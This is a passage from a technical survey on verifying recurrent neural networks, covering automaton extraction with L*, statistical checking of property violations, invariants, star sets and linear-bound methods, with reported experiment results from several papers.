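The loop can also get stuck. If the network outputs 0.39 on aa, the word is not a failure, and the error of 0.02 is too small to make it a counterexample. The search will keep returning aa until the user lowers the error tolerance or excludes the word.

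Rounding can make the result unclear when the output is very close to the threshold, because different software may compute slightly different outputs for the same network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how an annual contest for verification tools handles this. The organisers run every reported counterexample in one fixed software environment. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that reported it still gets its points, but the counterexample does not count against a rival tool that claims to have proved the property.

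### Property-directed verification

*Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2022) extends the 2020 paper *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* and makes replay part of the learning loop. The networks accept or reject words, so a network that outputs a score needs a threshold to fit this setting. The specification is a deterministic automaton that accepts every word the network is allowed to accept. For a network that recognises XML documents, the specification might accept only words in which a closing tag eventually follows every opening tag.

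The method works as follows:

1. Run L* on the network until it proposes an automaton H.
2. Check whether H accepts any word that the specification forbids. Both are deterministic automata, so a graph search answers this exactly.
3. If there is such a word, run the network on it. If the network accepts the word, report a failure. If not, give the word to L* as a counterexample and return to step 1.
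4. If H meets the specification, draw random words and look for one that the network accepts and H rejects. If one turns up, give it to L* and return to step 1. Otherwise, report that the network satisfies the specification.

With a weighted automaton, step 2 would be the NP-hard search for the heaviest word.

To test the method, Khmelnitsky and colleagues generated 30 random automata with five symbols and up to 30 states, and trained an LSTM on each. The largest networks had four layers and a hidden dimension of 600. They made 138 specifications by turning some rejecting states of the original automata into accepting ones. A network that had learned its automaton perfectly would satisfy all its specifications, so every violation is a mistake by the network. They compared their method with random testing and with plain extraction, which completes the automaton before checking it. They limited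 each run to ten minutes.

| Method | Average time (seconds) | Specifications with a failure found | Average length of failing word | Average number of words run on the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 92 | 122 | 111 | 286,063 |
| Plain extraction | 444 | 30 | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed | 21 | 109 | 11 | 28,318 |

Plain extraction did badly because it built large automata, averaging 319 states compared with 26 for the property-directed method. Much of the extra detail was irrelevant to the specification.

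The average times make the property-directed method's advantage over random testing look larger than it is. Random testing used a formula that requires about 16.6 million words before it can report that a specification holds. At its average speed of about 3,100 words per second, that takes an hour and a half, so the 16 runs that found no failure probably all hit the time limit. Excluding those runs lowers random testing's average time from 92 seconds to about 25. The property-directed method used a formula that requires a thousandth as many words for its first check. Its clearest benefit is that its failing words are about a tenth as long as those from random testing, which makes them easier to understand.

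A short failing word can also lead to many longer ones. In one case, the method found that a network wrongly accepted abcee, and abce formed a loop in the extracted automaton. Khmelnitsky and colleagues therefore repeated abce up to 100 times before the final e, and the network wrongly accepted all of these words. They searched for such loops automatically and found them for 81 of the 109 failing words, counting a loop only if more than 20 of the repetitions failed.

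### What "satisfied" means

Random testing found failures for at least 13 specifications where the property-directed method found none. The property-directed method averaged 21 seconds per run, so at most four of its 138 runs can have timed out. It must therefore have reported "satisfied" in at least nine cases where the network had a known failure.

This is consistent with its guarantee. By the theorem, the words on which the network violates the specification have a total probability below ε, with at most a γ chance of error. Both ε and γ were 0.0005 in this experiment. The verdict therefore allows rare failures, and random testing could find some of them because it tried about ten times as many words.

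The guarantee also depends on how step 4 draws its words. Khmelnitsky and colleagues tried three methods, with a limit of five minutes. Drawing from a fixed distribution revealed 94 mistakes, drawing from the current automaton H revealed 109, and a search guided by the network's outputs revealed 30. The theorem assumes independent draws from a fixed distribution. When the words come from H, the distribution changes with every new automaton, and the program also avoids drawing the same word twice. The guarantee is therefore less clear when drawing from H reveals no mistakes.

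The same method can check whether small edits to a word change the network's classification. A word of 500 symbols over a two-letter alphabet has about 2.6 × 10¹¹ variants with at most five substitutions, too many to test individually. On two simple languages, the property-directed method took 15.7 seconds on average, compared with 24.0 and 32.5 seconds for two kinds of random testing. All three methods found the networks robust, again with only a statistical guarantee.

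An edit can change a word's correct label, so the network is not always wrong to change its verdict. Wang and colleagues (2019) used an extracted automaton to judge whether an altered word should keep its label, and tested this on small languages over the symbols 0 and 1. But the judgement is wrong if the automaton misclassifies the altered word.

### Learning only the violations

In *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Mayr, Visca and Yovine (2020) use L* to learn the set of violations, the words that the network accepts but the property forbids, without extracting an automaton for the network itself. To answer a membership query, their program runs the network and the property on the same word. The property can be any program that returns yes or no, even another network. They also present this approach in a journal article, *Property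 Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*.

If the learned automaton accepts anything, at least one query has already found a real violation. If it accepts nothing and the final random sample of m words contained no violation, the total probability of violations is at most

ln(1/δ)/m

with confidence 1 − δ.

Learning a network's violations of a property directly can be better than checking an extracted automaton. In one test, the network had learned how a car's cruise control behaves, and the property was about the order of braking and accelerating. Plain extraction often ran out of time, and five of the seven automata it produced violated the property. But among two million random sequences, Mayr and colleagues found none on which both the network and one of these automata violated it, so the violations were probably extraction errors. Learning the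 violations directly took less than a second per run and found none.

When failures are rare, though, this method is no more than random testing. L* begins by querying a few very short words, and if none is a violation, its first automaton accepts nothing. If a random sample then contains no violation either, the run ends with that automaton, having learned nothing about the network's structure. The property-directed method does learn such structure and can use it to predict failures that no random word has revealed.

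This weakness appeared in a test with two kinds of brackets. The network misclassified 0.4% of test sequences. Judging by the reported times, four of the five runs at the loosest setting stopped within a few hundredths of a second without finding a mistake. The fifth found one after about 90 seconds.

The method did much better on a network that flags abnormal computer logs. The network computes a log's probability and treats the log as normal if that probability exceeds 2 × 10⁻⁷. It had flagged every abnormal log in a test set of 33,600 logs. Mayr and colleagues then checked whether it ever treated a log as normal when the log contained any of the 12 symbols that appeared only in abnormal logs. Every run found such a log, the first after an average of 1.3 or 5.6 seconds, depending on the setting.

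Another of their networks was meant to recognise a feature of DNA sequences of length 50. The program checked about 106,000 sequences in just under 15 minutes and found no violation. This gives 99.99% confidence that the probability of a violation is below 0.009%. If the sequences were drawn uniformly, there could still be up to about 10²⁶ violations.

*Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar loop for sequences of numbers. When its exact checker finds a small input change that flips the automaton's output, the method runs the changed input on the network. If the network's output also flips, the failure is real. Otherwise, the method uses the example to improve the automaton. Acceptance again comes with a statistical guarantee.

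### Unrolling, invariants and star sets

A proof that covers every input has to use the network's weights. Suppose a network has one hidden unit h, which starts at 0. Reading the letter a changes h to max(0, h/2 + 1), and reading b changes it to max(0, h/2 − 1). The output is the final value of h. On the input aa, h goes from 0 to 1 and then to 1.5.

One approach is to unroll the network by making one copy of it for each position in the word. This produces a feed-forward network that existing tools can analyse, but its size grows with the length of the word. A network with fifty hidden units, unrolled over a word of twenty symbols, has a thousand hidden units. Khmelnitsky and colleagues describe one such method as complete, meaning that it can settle every property it applies to, but it applies only to properties that depend on a limited number of steps.

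An inductive invariant avoids unrolling. It is a condition that holds at the start and that every symbol preserves, so it holds after any number of symbols. In the example, "h is at most 2" is an invariant because h starts at 0, and if h is at most 2, then so is h/2 + 1. This proves that no word, however long, can push the output above 2. Finding a suitable invariant is difficult for a network with many units. Khmelnitsky and colleagues mention a method that computes invariants for networks that process audio, although it also verifies properties only over a set time interval.

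Other tools track the set of hidden vectors that the network could reach. A star set describes such a set by a centre, several directions, and linear limits on how far one can move in those directions. Multiplying a star set by a matrix gives another star set exactly. A ReLU unit whose input may be positive or negative can split the set in two, so an exact analysis may have to track exponentially many sets. Ladner and colleagues list NNV as a tool that uses star sets for recurrent networks, either exactly or with a looser region that avoids some of the splitting.

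### Replacing curves with lines

A cheaper method encloses each unit between two straight lines. Suppose the input x of a ReLU unit lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above it. Then

ux/(u − l) ≤ max(0, x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

For words of length 2 in the example, let v₁ and v₂ be 1 if the symbol in that position is a and −1 if it is b. The first input is v₁, which lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ ≤ 0.5v₁ + 0.5. The second input is 0.5h₁ + v₂, which lies between −1 and 1.5, so h₂ ≤ 0.6(0.5h₁ + v₂) + 0.6. Substituting the first bound into the second gives

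h₂ ≤ 0.15v₁ + 0.6v₂ + 0.75.

This one formula covers all four words. Its maximum is 1.5, for aa, which is exactly the network's output. For ab it gives 0.3, although the network outputs 0. In larger networks, some coefficients are negative, and for those the calculation uses the lower line instead of the upper one, just as the two-vector bound for signed automata switches between U and L.

The looseness comes from units whose inputs can have either sign, and in a recurrent network it can grow with every step. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, reduce it by splitting such units into two cases. In the example, we can split the second unit when the network reads ab. If its input is negative, the output is 0. If its input is positive, the output equals 0.5h₁ − 1, which is at most −0.5, so this case cannot occur. The bound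 for ab drops from 0.3 to the correct value of 0.

Each split can double the number of cases, so Lin and Hong first estimate which units influence the output most. They consider the top five and allow at most 31 splits. If every case passes, they have a proof; otherwise the result is "unknown", because the network may still be correct. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) also adjusts its linear bounds for each input. For example, it proves that a speech model still recognises the word "stop" after small changes to the recording.

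Lin and Hong tested simple recurrent networks with 16 to 128 hidden units on images cut into 8 to 32 steps and on pen strokes of 30 to 45 steps. For each of 50 inputs, they allowed every step to change by a small distance and increased that distance until the method without splitting failed. They then tried splitting at that distance. For networks with ReLU units, the table gives the number of inputs for which splitting produced a proof, out of those on which the method without splitting had failed.

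| Input | Steps | 16 hidden units | 64 hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 8 | 24 of 43 | 32 of 50 |
| Images | 32 | 18 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| Pen strokes | 30 | 20 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Pen strokes | 45 | 5 of 50 | 3 of 50 |

Splitting helps less on longer sequences, where the same number of splits removes a smaller share of the looseness. The LSTM tests went only up to 32 hidden units and seven time steps, and at seven time steps splitting produced a proof for 8 to 15 of the 50 inputs. These figures measure the improvement from splitting, not the share of inputs the method can verify at a given distance. The distance rose in increments of 0.001, so a success may extend the verified distance by only that much.

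### From one input to every word

These proofs cover infinitely many inputs, all of them close to one original input. *Cert-RNN* (2021) likewise defines certification as checking the region around a data point. Hong and colleagues note that such checkers usually fix the sequence length in advance and vary only the values.

That is useful for images and sound but not for words over a finite alphabet. If each symbol is a vector with a single 1, any two different symbols are about 1.41 apart, but the largest change in Lin and Hong's tests was 0.1. A proof for changes that small covers only one word, and running the network once on that word would answer the same question.

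The line method isn't limited to small changes, as the two-symbol example shows. Its final formula has one term per position, so we can maximize it over all words of a given length by picking the symbol that gives the largest term in each position. Repeating the calculation for every length up to k would give a sound upper bound on the network's output, without any extraction error, and the computation would grow only polynomially with k. But allowing every symbol in every position makes the input ranges much wider, so the bound would probably be very loose for words of 20 symbols.

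Branch and bound could tighten this bound. Once a search has fixed the first few symbols, one run of the network gives the exact hidden vector, and the linear bounds only have to cover the remaining positions. The extracted automaton could also help, because running its heaviest words through the network quickly gives a high output that the network can reach, which lets the search discard more prefixes. None of the experiments above used this combination.

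Software for such a test exists. The 2026 contest report by Ladner and colleagues lists α,β-CROWN, NNV and PyRAT as supporting recurrent networks, as does the previous year's report by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. However, the contest offers little evidence of how well these tools handle recurrent networks. The 2026 report gives network types for 25 of its 30 benchmarks, and none of those 25 uses a recurrent network.

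For now, the choice depends on the user's access to the network and the kind of answer they need. The learning methods only have to run the network, so they work with any architecture and have handled networks with hundreds of hidden units in well under a minute. They find real failures but cannot prove that there are none. The direct methods need the network's weights and have been tested mostly on smaller networks and inputs of fixed length, but when they succeed, they prove that the property holds for every input in the region they cover.
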